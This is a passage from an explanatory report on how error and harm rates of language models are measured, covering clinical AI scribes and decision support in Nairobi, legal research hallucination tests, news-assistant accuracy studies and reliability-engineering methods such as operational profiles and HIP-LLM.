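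Abraham and colleagues argue that people who know the industry can learn more from the database than an algorithm can. They identified Cruise's arrival in California in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023 as turning points from the entries, and both were also important in the official record. But they already knew the history, so this is weak evidence that experts could do the same for an unfamiliar technology. They also acknowledge that these events changed the number of cars on the road rather than how dangerous each car was.

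From late 2020 to late 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat while autonomous driving increased, so incidents per mile appeared to fall. The fall was small enough to be chance (p = 0.274), but nobody could have looked for it without the mileage data. For chatbots and most other AI uses, press reports can show that a kind of harm exists. If they track the harm no better than they tracked collisions in California, a rise or fall in the number of reports is not evidence that the harm has become more or less common.

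## Error rates of language models in clinics

A clinic can give a general-purpose model a single job, such as drafting visit notes or checking a clinician's decisions. The clinic also keeps patients' records, so an accident rate should be easier to calculate there than for a public chatbot that people ask about suicide. So far, though, researchers have mostly measured errors rather than accidents.

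### Three denominators

Suppose AI contributes to ten harms in a hospital in one year. The table, which uses invented numbers, shows the rate of harm under each of Santoro's three possible denominators.

| Denominator | Amount in the year | Harms per million |
|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | 2,000,000 | 5 |
| AI-assisted decisions | 100,000 | 100 |
| Patient encounters | 20,000 | 500 |

All three rates are correct, and the highest is 100 times the lowest. The rate per output is the easiest to change without making anyone safer. If the software ran twice as often in the background and the ten harms stayed the same, the rate would halve. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a fault that would have lowered the rate in this way at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. While staff were testing the software, acknowledging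 one alert could set off another check, which could produce another alert. Fixing the fault reduced the number of useless outputs, which would have raised the rate of any harms per output.

Encounters are the easiest to count, but an encounter in which AI played a trivial part counts the same as one in which it drove the diagnosis. Decisions are closer to where AI affects care, but most electronic records don't mark which ones involved AI. Santoro thinks better logging could fix that. Even a perfectly measured rate would not show that AI caused the harms. To show that, researchers have to compare patients treated with and without AI, as in drug trials.

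### Errors in AI-drafted notes

An AI scribe listens to a medical visit and drafts the note, which the doctor is supposed to check before signing. Thirty-one doctors at the University of California, Davis, volunteered to try one in July and August 2024, and it drafted 7,545 notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports the doctors' ratings of 356 of these drafts.

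The doctors rated drafts from their own visits, usually on the same day. They graded each error from 0 to 5 according to the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. Reporting an electrocardiogram as an echocardiogram was a 2. Putting the wrong dose in the treatment plan was a 4, and so was including an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain when the doctor had not proposed it.

About a third of the drafts had an error graded 1 or higher. Something was missing from 18% of drafts, and 11.5% contained something made up. Nineteen drafts, or 5.3%, had an error graded 4 or 5. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be from about 3% to 8%. The study didn't compare the drafts with notes doctors wrote themselves, so it doesn't show whether the scribe made the records better or worse.

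Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, gave seven commercial scribes the same recordings of eight acted consultations and compared each summary with a checked transcript. Their percentages imply that the 56 summaries contained about 204 errors, and that four doctors graded about 15 of these as severe, or roughly one severe error for every four summaries. The rate at UC Davis was one for every 15 drafts. The two studies used different severity scales, but the method of checking probably matters too. A doctor rating a draft hours later may have forgotten a detail it left out, which a transcript would show.

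Omissions made up 84% of the errors in Draper and colleagues' study, but only about 9 of 171 were severe, compared with 3 of 16 hallucinations. To combine frequency with severity, they gave each error a score based on its average grade w, from 1 for irrelevant to 5 for fatal:

score = e^w − e

An error graded 1 scores zero, one graded 2 (negligible) scores 4.7 and one graded 4 (very relevant) scores 51.9. A very relevant error therefore counts as much as 11 negligible ones. If the score were simply the grade, it would count as much as two. A hospital choosing between a scribe that makes many small errors and one that makes a few serious ones could choose differently depending on which score it used.

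Published error rates also differ in their denominators. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports 46 errors in 2,160 details from simulated medication histories, or about 2%. At that rate, a note with 50 such details would contain one error on average, so the figure is not necessarily better than an error in a third of drafts. *Beyond human ears* cites hallucination rates of about 1–3% for AI scribes and notes that some studies count only factual inaccuracies while others include omissions.

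These studies don't show how many errors doctors catch. At UC Davis, the scribe's vendor could supply editing data for 960 individual notes. Doctors had changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes completely unedited. If serious errors were as common in the unedited drafts as in the rest, then

0.053 × 0.149 ≈ 0.008

of all notes, or about 60 of the 7,545, went into the record with a serious error untouched. The real number could be lower, because doctors may leave a draft alone when they can see that it is right. It could also be higher, because a doctor can change a few words and still miss the error that matters.

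A doctor who overlooks an error when signing a note will probably also overlook it when rating the draft, so the 5.3% from the doctors' ratings covers only errors they noticed. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* also relied on clinicians to audit their own notes. To measure how many errors remain in signed notes, an independent reviewer would have to compare the notes with recordings of the visits.

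### Decision support in Nairobi

Penda's AI tool, AI Consult, checks the patient's record while the clinician fills it in. At several points in the visit, it sends the record, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. It then shows green for no concern, yellow for advice that the clinician can choose to open, or red for a warning that the clinician has to acknowledge. The clinician still makes every decision. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, provide most of the care and treat patients of all ages.

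From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues, a team from Penda and OpenAI, compared 20,589 visits with the tool to 18,990 without it. These add up to 39,579, but the paper gives the total as 39,849. OpenAI paid for the study and selected the 108 doctors who rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. The raters did not know which clinicians had used AI.

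The ratings measured the clinicians' errors, with or without help, rather than GPT-4o's. After the first month, which Penda used to introduce the tool, diagnostic errors were 16% less common with it (interval 7% to 24%) and treatment errors were 13% less common (interval 7% to 18%). According to the paper, the tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18.1 visits and one treatment error for every 13.9. Together, these figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

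The error rate was 49%, but most of these errors did not leave the patient noticeably ill. When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance, and fewer than four in ten patients answered. Patients' feelings about their care are also an imperfect guide to its quality. Patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), presumably because they got the medicine they came for.

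The raters often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. When two doctors rated the same visit, their agreement on treatment errors was not far above chance (kappa 0.22). Random disagreement tends to blur a difference between groups, so it is more likely to have hidden some of the improvement than to have created it. But it makes the 49% hard to interpret, because a stricter or more lenient panel would have produced a different number. Longer notes may also have biased the comparison. Clinicians with the tool wrote more, and the raters saw only the records, so part of the improvement may be in what clinicians wrote down rather than in how they treated patients.

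Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, seven about patients in the AI group and five about patients in the other. Each group had one death. Reviewers found no case in which AI Consult's advice had actively caused harm. The patient who died in the AI group was an infant with low oxygen. The tool had issued several red alerts, including one recommending oxygen, which the clinician may never have seen.

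Staff reported no harm in 20,589 visits, so by the rule of three, the upper bound on the rate of harm is about 1 in 6,900 visits. The tool produced 155,450 responses in those visits, which gives an upper bound of about 1 in 52,000 responses. Both bounds assume that staff reported every harm, an assumption as doubtful here as it is for the side effects of medicines.

### A randomised trial of patient outcomes

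A later trial at Penda followed patients more closely. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025. Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after their visit and lost touch with about 1% of them. A panel of family doctors, who did not know which group a patient was in, decided whether the treatment had failed. They counted it as a failure if the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

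Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results probably point in opposite directions because the groups had different mixes of clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the other group's. If failures were more common at clinics like that one, this difference would inflate the AI group's raw rate, just as a chatbot's pooled rate rises when people ask it more medical questions.

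The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Reliably detecting a fall to 1.5% would take about 32,000 patients, with the same allowance for clustering. The trial recorded 27 hospital admissions and 6 deaths, and reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. Simulations cited in the paper suggest that detecting a modest effect on such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so a trial of that size is conceivable, but the investigators decided against extending theirs because of the logistics and cost.

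The panel also rated the records of 2,000 visits and judged diagnoses and treatment plans more appropriate in the AI group. Judging by the records, clinicians in both Penda studies did better work with the tool, but neither study could show that their patients came to less harm.

### From an error to an accident

For a model's error to cause an accident, it has to be clinically important, the clinician has to miss it, it has to change the patient's care, and the change has to injure the patient. We can write the accident rate as a product:

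accidents per visit = important errors per visit × share that the clinician misses × share that then reach the patient × share of those that cause injury

The best figures for this chain come from an earlier version of AI Consult, which gave advice only when a clinician pressed a button. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of doctors reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which clinicians used this version.

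| Step | Finding | Per 1,000 visits |
|---|---|---|
| The tool gives potentially harmful advice | 115 of 1,469 visits | 78 |
| The clinician adopts some or all of it | 67 of those 115 | 46 |
| It changes what the patient takes or does | Not measured | Unknown |
| The patient comes to harm | No cases found | 0 to about 2 |

The last row uses the rule of three. With no injuries among the 67 patients whose clinicians adopted the advice, the share injured could be as high as 3/67, or 4.5%. Multiplying 0.046 by 0.045 gives about 0.002, or 2 per 1,000 visits. Applying the rule of three directly to 1,469 visits without an injury gives the same answer, so breaking the rate into steps does not make it more precise. Clinicians used the tool in 36,670 visits over those three months. If the reviewed visits were typical, anywhere from zero to about 75 patients could have been injured.

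The steps are more useful for finding where to intervene. Clinicians adopted, at least in part, 58% of the potentially harmful advice. But when their own notes already contained a safety concern, the tool's advice reduced the risk in only about a fifth of cases. Helping clinicians recognise bad advice and act on good advice might therefore do as much for patients as a better model.

In this study, advice counted as adopted if it appeared in the final record, even though the patient might never have bought the medicine or a pharmacist might have questioned the prescription. The chain also leaves out harm that the tool fails to prevent. In three of the seven safety reports about Korom and colleagues' AI group, the tool had failed to suggest a safer alternative. In one of these cases, a clinician had prescribed a drug unsuitable for early pregnancy. A randomised trial includes these failures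 and any harm the tool prevents, because it compares everything that happens to the two groups.

Even the first figure depends on who grades the responses. Penda's own quality team had audited 100 visits during early use of the same version and found no unsafe advice in the 99 it could assess. If 7.8% of responses had been potentially harmful by the team's standards, the chance of finding none in 99 would have been about 1 in 3,000. Unless the tool had become much worse in the meantime, the two groups of reviewers must have judged harm differently.

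The UC Davis study of AI scribes measured only the first step, the rate of serious errors in drafts, which was 5.3%. Suppose that doctors miss 10% of these errors, that 10% of the missed errors affect the patient's care, and that 10% of those cause an injury. The result is 53 injuries per million notes. If all three shares are 30% instead, the result is about 1,400. If our estimate of each share could be off by a factor of three, the accident rate could be off by a factor of 27.

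Measuring those shares would be slow. At UC Davis, the scribe recorded diabetes in a patient who didn't have it. If the doctor missed that error, it might cause no harm until another doctor read the note years later. Researchers would also have to measure the shares for dangerous errors specifically. In Nairobi, the model once expanded "FGC", short for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". A clinician would probably notice that more often than a plausible but wrong dose, so a catch rate for all errors could overstate how often clinicians catch the dangerous ones.

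### Another clinic, model or specialty

The trial's results were fairly consistent across Penda's clinics, with estimates favouring the tool at 14 of the 16, although each clinic's estimate was very uncertain. But the clinics share the same management, software and training, and Korom and colleagues' results suggest that these matter a great deal. In the first month of their study, clinicians with the tool left almost as many red alerts unresolved as clinicians without it would have received. Slow software was delaying some of the advice, and treatment errors were only 4% less common with the tool, a difference that could have been due to chance.

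Penda sped up the software, coached the clinicians and showed them how their handling of alerts compared with their colleagues'. The reduction in treatment errors then rose to 13%. Another network that installed the same model without these steps might see a reduction closer to the first month's.

Changing the model can also change the error rate. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* found that note quality varied between language models given the same instructions. Draper and colleagues tested seven scribes, whose median omissions per consultation ranged from 1 to 6. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* found that none of the six products it compared was consistently free of errors. The Penda trial used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and Agweyu and colleagues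 describe the trial's results as a benchmark for that time rather than a fixed estimate of what such tools can do.

The error rate also depends on the mix of patients. In Draper and colleagues' tests, the median number of errors was 5 for a consultation about a rash and 0 for one about headaches. The doctor had been clear about the headache diagnosis but unsure about the rash. A scribe's error rate could therefore rise when a clinic starts seeing more patients with uncertain diagnoses, even if the software stays the same.

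There is less evidence on whether error rates from one specialty apply to another. Taylor and colleagues found similar scores across specialties, but most of their ratings came from family doctors and internists. The three ear, nose and throat surgeons found nothing wrong with the 26 drafts they rated. Yet doctors had changed a median of 34% of the words in the 21 notes from that specialty that had editing data, compared with 8% in family practice. The surgeons may have been rewriting accurate drafts in their own style, or they may have been more lenient about what counted as an error. Dentistry has no rate to compare, because *For the record*, a review of the field, found no studies of AI-generated clinical notes.

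Changing the language seems to matter less, at least in tests on written cases. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* cites a study in Rwanda in which models scored 0.2 to 0.3 points lower on a five-point scale when the cases were in Kinyarwanda, but still higher than local clinicians. These tests measured the quality of the models' answers and did not cover what clinicians did with them.

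A hospital can measure its own error rate with fairly little work instead of relying on someone else's. The doctors at UC Davis took a median of 38 seconds to enter each rating, so entering 356 would take about four hours, plus the time to read the drafts. The hospital could repeat this whenever the vendor updated the model. Measuring harm again after each update would mean following thousands of patients, and the Penda trial followed more than 9,000 but did not establish whether the tool had made them safer.

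## Error rates of language models in legal research and news

Researchers can rarely see what people ask legal research tools or news chatbots, so they write their own questions and grade the answers, whereas a hospital can measure its AI scribe's error rate from the notes of real visits. The published error rates for legal and news tools range from about a sixth to four-fifths of answers, depending on which questions the researchers chose and what they counted as an error.

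### Specialist tools for lawyers

By early 2024, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters were selling lawyers AI tools that search a legal database and then have a language model write an answer from the documents they find, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" citations. A hallucination is false information that a model presents as fact. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani et al., 2024) tested such claims with 202 questions.

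The researchers copied 40 of the questions from a bar exam course and an existing test for language models, and wrote or adapted the rest. Eighty questions covered general law, and 70 covered points that differed between courts or had changed over time. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as which judge wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. They registered the questions before running the test, so nobody could accuse them of keeping only those that produced errors.

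They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it, and as incomplete if the tool refused to reply or gave no source for its main claims. The last column of the table leaves out incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
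| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | About 18% | About 47% |

Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about as small a share of questions as Lexis+ AI. But it searches only articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, and it seldom gave a complete answer. When it did, the answer was wrong nearly half the time.

Westlaw's answers were also longer, at 350 words on average compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more room for mistakes. If Lexis+ AI's errors were spread evenly through its text, the chance of at least one in a 350-word answer would be

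1 − 0.83^(350/219) ≈ 0.26

so length could explain about half of the gap between 17% and 33%. A lawyer who has to check every sentence might care more about errors per page than errors per answer.

LexisNexis defined hallucination more narrowly, so that a citation passes if it links to a real document. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered a real case that another judge had decided. The answer is wrong, but the citation passes LexisNexis's test. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes a broader test, under which the cited authority must support each important claim in the right jurisdiction and on the right date. The error rate would then be calculated per claim instead of per answer.

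### The dispute with Thomson Reuters

The first version of the Stanford study left out Westlaw's main AI research tool because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. The researchers tested Ask Practical Law AI instead, and critics said they had compared different kinds of products, according to LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024). Thomson Reuters then gave them access to the Westlaw tool, which hallucinated nearly twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

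Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). The tests used hundreds of real-world questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Lerner reported in Law360 Pulse that LexisNexis also said its internal research showed a lower hallucination rate.

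Thomson Reuters' 90% and Stanford's 42% for Westlaw could both be correct. Stanford's figure excludes incomplete answers, and counting those as correct would raise it to 67%. The questions might account for the rest of the gap, because Stanford's were deliberately challenging. Thomson Reuters was trying to measure something closer to what its customers experience, but it also had an interest in the result.

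Magesh and colleagues used a hard test to check vendors' claims that retrieval had solved the problem of hallucinations. That was a fair way to check, but they do not present their figures as an estimate of how often lawyers encounter hallucinations. Other writers sometimes omit this limit. For example, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (June 2026) states that such systems hallucinate "at rates of 17%-33%". The tests were two years old by then, and LexisNexis had released a second generation of its tool shortly after them.

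### Newer legal tests

In October 2025 the evaluation company Vals AI published *VLAIR*, which tested ChatGPT and three specialist tools on 200 US legal research questions and compared them with lawyers who worked without AI. The four products scored within four points of each other, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Alexi, one of the specialist vendors, reports that it scored 80% for accuracy and the lawyers 71%.

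The lawyers' score is the most useful addition because it shows that a tool can make many errors and still do better than the person it assists. But with 200 questions, each score has a margin of error of about six points, so the test can't rank the four products and only just separates Alexi from the lawyers. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that some major vendors stayed out, and that at least one took part but did not want its results made public. If vendors can withdraw after seeing their scores, the published scores will probably make the market look better than it is.

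The error rate also depends on the kind of legal source. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) reports that models got 66.9% of their mentions of precedents wrong, but only 14.8% of their mentions of laws. The same model could therefore look several times safer on a test about laws than on one about precedents.

### Invented citations in court

Court decisions record what happens when lawyers miss these errors. Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a database called *AI Hallucination Cases*, which collects decisions in cases where AI produced false content, usually citations to cases that don't exist. One of its earliest entries is a New York case from June 2023 in which a lawyer relied on ChatGPT.

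The database held an estimated 712 decisions at the end of 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that by October 2026 a public tracker, probably the same one, listed 2,203 court matters, 1,264 of them from 2026. If it is the same one, about 230 of the older matters were added after 2025, and the monthly number of matters in 2026 was between 1.9 and 2.6 times the number in 2025, depending on how many of those 230 date from 2025.

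The database does not track the use of AI in court filings, according to its description reproduced in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, so the count alone doesn't give a rate. If people filed three times as many AI-assisted documents each month in 2026, the rate of invented citations per filing fell.

The count is also incomplete, because a case enters the database only after somebody notices the false citation and a judge writes about it. Publicity can raise the count, as it can with reports of side effects, because Charlotin invites readers to send him cases.

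A missing denominator also makes it hard to compare tools. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) notes that most of the reported incidents came from consumer chatbots rather than legal research platforms. The platforms may well be safer, but chatbots would also account for most incidents if far more people used them to write filings, or if platform users checked their citations more carefully. The incidents do show that lawyers' checks sometimes fail. Stanford's test could not show this because it examined only the tools' answers.

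### Questions about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran a much larger test with the BBC. Their report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), covers 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. In May and June 2025, the broadcasters asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "Is Trump starting a trade war?" Journalists then graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

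They checked whether each answer was accurate, had sources that supported it, separated opinion from fact, added its own opinions to a broadcaster's reporting, and gave enough context. On each criterion, they rated the answer as having no problem, some problem or a significant problem. A significant inaccuracy was one that could materially mislead the reader.

The most quoted result is that 45% of answers had at least one significant problem. Significant problems with sourcing appeared in 31% of answers, with accuracy in 20%, and with context in 14%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, about twice the rate of any other assistant. Most of these were sourcing problems, such as naming a broadcaster as the source without linking to anything the broadcaster had published.

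We can use the grades to recalculate the rate with other definitions of an error. If we count only significant factual inaccuracies and leave out misquotations, there are 135 for ChatGPT, 124 for Copilot, 94 for Gemini and 111 for Perplexity, which is 464 of 2,709 answers, or 17%. If we count every problem, however minor, the rate is 81%.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant factual inaccuracy | Any factual inaccuracy, including minor ones |
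|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 20% | 51% |
| Copilot | 37% | 18% | 45% |
| Gemini | 76% | 14% | 50% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 16% | 46% |
| All four | 45% | 17% | 48% |

Gemini is worst in the first column and best in the second. Chance could easily explain its lead over Perplexity on factual accuracy, but not its lead over ChatGPT. Gemini also had significant problems with quotations in 20% of its answers that contained quotations. Counting misquotations as inaccuracies removes Gemini's lead and puts the inaccuracy rates of all four assistants between 18% and 22%.

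None of these definitions is correct for everyone. A broadcaster whose name appears on a claim it never made has reason to care about sourcing. Someone who only wants to know whether Turkey is in the European Union doesn't need a link to the source if the answer is right.

### Test questions and real use

The broadcasters took their questions from real searches, which makes the test more realistic than many. But the 45% is not the rate an ordinary user encounters, because the broadcasters chose questions that many of them had published something about and asked each one equally often, regardless of how many people were searching for the answer.

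The error rate depended heavily on the choice of questions. When asked whether Trump was starting a trade war, the assistants gave answers with a significant problem other than sourcing 48% of the time, compared with 9% when asked how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A test made up of questions like the second would have produced a much lower overall rate.

The 2,709 answers were not independent, because there were only 30 questions and the assistants tended to fail on the same ones. For example, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Pope Francis as the current pope weeks after his death. The margin of error on the 45% would be about two percentage points if the answers were independent, and 18 points if all the answers to a question succeeded or failed together, since the test would then amount to 30 observations. The real margin for news questions in general lies between these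 figures.

The test also differed from normal use in ways that could raise or lower the error rate. Each prompt asked the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's sources where possible. Several broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks for the test. The organisers had to finalise the questions well in advance, so the test probably covered fewer breaking stories than people normally ask about, and the assistants handle those stories badly.

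A Polish readership research company, Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa, presented a smaller repeat in January 2026, using 60 queries each for ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości* (Markowska, 2026) reports that 46% of the answers had at least one significant error. That is close to the earlier 45%, but Gemini's rate fell from 76% to 57% and ChatGPT's rose from 36% to 55%, both larger changes than chance would plausibly produce.

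The Polish rate also varied with the subject. It was 33% for topics from national newspapers, 44% for local newspapers, 60% for specialist magazines and 67% for luxury women's magazines. Each group had only about 45 answers on average, so the exact figures are uncertain, but someone asking about gardening or health may well get more errors than someone asking about national politics.

Lawyers' questions differ from other people's too. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that people without a lawyer may get more hallucinations because they describe their problems in everyday language and start from mistaken ideas about the law. Magesh and colleagues point out that how people use a tool also depends on what they have heard about it. If lawyers learned that a tool was bad at recent case law and stopped using it for that, its error rate in use would fall without any change to the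 software.

An evaluator would need a random sample of real questions from the companies' logs to measure the error rate that users encounter. Grading would still be slow, since some of the EBU's journalists reported that checking a single answer could take several hours. At two hours each, grading a sample of 400 answers would take 800 hours and give a margin of error of about five percentage points.

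### Comparing products and versions

A test that can't estimate the error rate in real use can still compare two products that answer the same questions. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of Stanford's 202 questions and the Westlaw tool on 33%, a 16-point difference that was about twice the margin of error. A law firm choosing between them in 2024 could have used that result without expecting exactly the same rates in its own work. It would only have had to assume that its questions were similar enough to Stanford's for Lexis+ AI to hallucinate less often on them too.

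The same method can compare versions of one product. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently. GPT-5.1, since superseded, hallucinated citations more often than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024. A newer model was therefore not always safer for a lawyer to cite from, which a count of court cases could not have shown.

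Comparisons between tests are weaker when the questions change. In the BBC's own part of the news study, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in the first round, in December 2024, to 37% in the second. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop. But the second round used different questions, probably with fewer about breaking news, so some of the improvement may have come from an easier test. The BBC had also switched from paid to free versions of three of the four assistants, which may have hidden some improvement.

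Reusing the old questions wouldn't entirely solve the problem for news. "Who is the Pope?" was hard in May 2025 because the answer had just changed, and it is easier for a model trained a year later. Legal questions age more slowly, but once a test is public, its questions and answers can end up in a model's training data. An evaluator can keep some questions unpublished, though the vendor still receives each one when the evaluator enters it into the product.

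## Combining task rates by how often each task occurs

The legal and news tests measured error rates on questions that researchers had chosen. To estimate the rate in real use, an evaluator can measure the error rate for each kind of task and weight it by how often people use the system for that task. Engineers have long done this for ordinary software, and researchers have recently adapted the method to language models. It is the most developed answer to the claim that nobody can define a rate for a general-purpose system.

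### Operational profiles

John Musa, who managed software projects at Bell Labs, set out the idea of an operational profile in a 1993 article. To build one, an engineer lists the operations that a program performs and estimates how often each will occur. Musa's later StickyMinds article, *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, uses the example of Fone Follower, a disguised version of an AT&T product that forwarded calls and faxes. It puts faxes at 17% of operations, so they get 85 of the 500 test cases. In slides on the same example, Musa (1999) puts them at 15%.

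If each task i makes up a share wᵢ of all use and fails at a rate rᵢ, then

pooled rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

This is the formula that gave 3.45 harms per million conversations for the chatbot with two uses, drafting and medical advice.

Musa didn't expect the shares to be hard to find. The business side of a company often has usage data that its engineers don't know about, and an earlier release or a similar product can supply some of what's missing. He thought a profile with errors was far better than none.

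Those errors matter more when the task rates differ more. Suppose we know only that medical advice makes up between 5% and 20% of the chatbot's conversations. Drafting still causes 1 harm per million and medical advice 50, so the pooled rate is between 3.45 and 10.8. The company could say that its rate is below 15 per million, but not whether it is below 5. If medical advice caused only 2 harms per million, the pooled rate would be between 1.05 and 1.2, and a rough guess at the share would be enough.

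A company with its own logs can get a narrower range than 5% to 20%. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which assesses systems made of several language models working together, estimates each task's share from a usage log, with an interval that narrows as the log grows. If the chatbot's maker classified 400 randomly chosen conversations and 20 were medical, the medical share would be between about 3% and 7%, and the pooled rate between about 2.4 and 4.5. With 10,000 conversations and the same proportion, the pooled rate would be between about 3.2 and 3.7. Both pooled ranges assume that the two harm rates are exact, but those rates are much harder to measure than the shares.

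### Probability of failure on demand

A system that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency spends most of its life waiting, so failures per hour would be a poor measure of how well it works. Engineers instead use the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the system doesn't do its job when an emergency calls for it. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives the formula for a program that always responds to the same demand in the same way:

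probability of failure on demand = sum over all demands x of P(x) × F(x)

P(x) is the share of demands that are of type x. F(x) is 1 if the program fails dangerously on that type of demand and 0 if it doesn't. The result is the share of demands on which the program fails dangerously.

Shutdown software might have a single fault that makes it fail whenever two particular pumps stop together. At a plant where this happens in one emergency in 1,000, the software's probability of failure on demand is 0.001. At a plant with worse pumps, where it happens in one emergency in 100, the same software's probability of failure is 0.01. Each plant therefore has a definite failure rate, even though the fault is completely systematic.

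A conversation with a chatbot can also count as a demand. Because a chatbot's answers are partly random, F(x) becomes a probability between 0 and 1, and the rest of the formula stays the same. The reactor version counts only dangerous failures, so it is closer to an accident rate than most published AI error rates. It still isn't an accident rate, because the operators may prevent an accident by shutting the reactor down by hand.

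### The HIP-LLM method

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to general-purpose models. Its method, HIP-LLM, defines reliability as the probability that a model completes the next n tasks without a failure, when the tasks come at random from a stated operational profile. When n is 1, the failure rate per task is 1 minus the reliability.

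The evaluator sorts tasks into domains, such as coding and law, and then into subdomains, such as Python and C++. The model attempts test tasks from each subdomain, and the evaluator counts the successes. Some subdomains may have few tests, so HIP-LLM also uses results from other subdomains in the same domain to estimate each success rate. A model that does well at Python is probably also good at C++. The method treats separate domains as independent, so the coding results don't affect the estimate for law.

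In simplified form, suppose that what we already know points to a success rate of μ and deserves as much weight as ν tests. If the model then succeeds on C of N new tests, the estimate is

(C + μν) / (N + ν)

Say the model solves 12 of 20 C++ tasks, while its results in other languages suggest 85% and deserve the weight of 50 tests. The estimate is (12 + 42.5) / 70, or 78%, much higher than the 60% it scored on the C++ tasks alone. If it had solved 1,200 of 2,000 C++ tasks, the estimate would be 61%, because that many tests outweigh the other evidence. (The full method doesn't fix μ and ν in advance, but estimates them from all the results in the domain.)

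Experts could reasonably disagree about the starting assumptions, so HIP-LLM accepts ranges for them. An expert might expect a success rate between 80% and 90%, and give that expectation the weight of 30 to 100 tests. The simplified formula then gives 72% to 85% after 12 successes in 20 tests, but 60% to 61% after 1,200 successes in 2,000. HIP-LLM reports the whole range to show how much of the answer comes from the expert.

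The evaluator then weights the subdomains to get a success rate for each domain, and weights the domains to get a success rate p for the whole model. The weights can be fixed numbers, or probability distributions if the evaluator is unsure how people will use the model. The reliability over the next n tasks is pⁿ.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried the method on four models, all since superseded, using two sets of Python problems and two sets of reading questions. They had no usage data, so they weighted each test set by its size. The table gives each model's share of correct answers, and the last column applies the weights directly to those scores.

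| | Basic Python | Data-science Python | Yes/no reading questions | School reading exam | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of profile | 3% | 12% | 41% | 44% | |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.0% | 49.0% | 89.0% | 82.0% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 47.1% | 42.0% | 90.9% | 55.2% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.0% | 49.3% | 90.0% | 84.0% | 81% |
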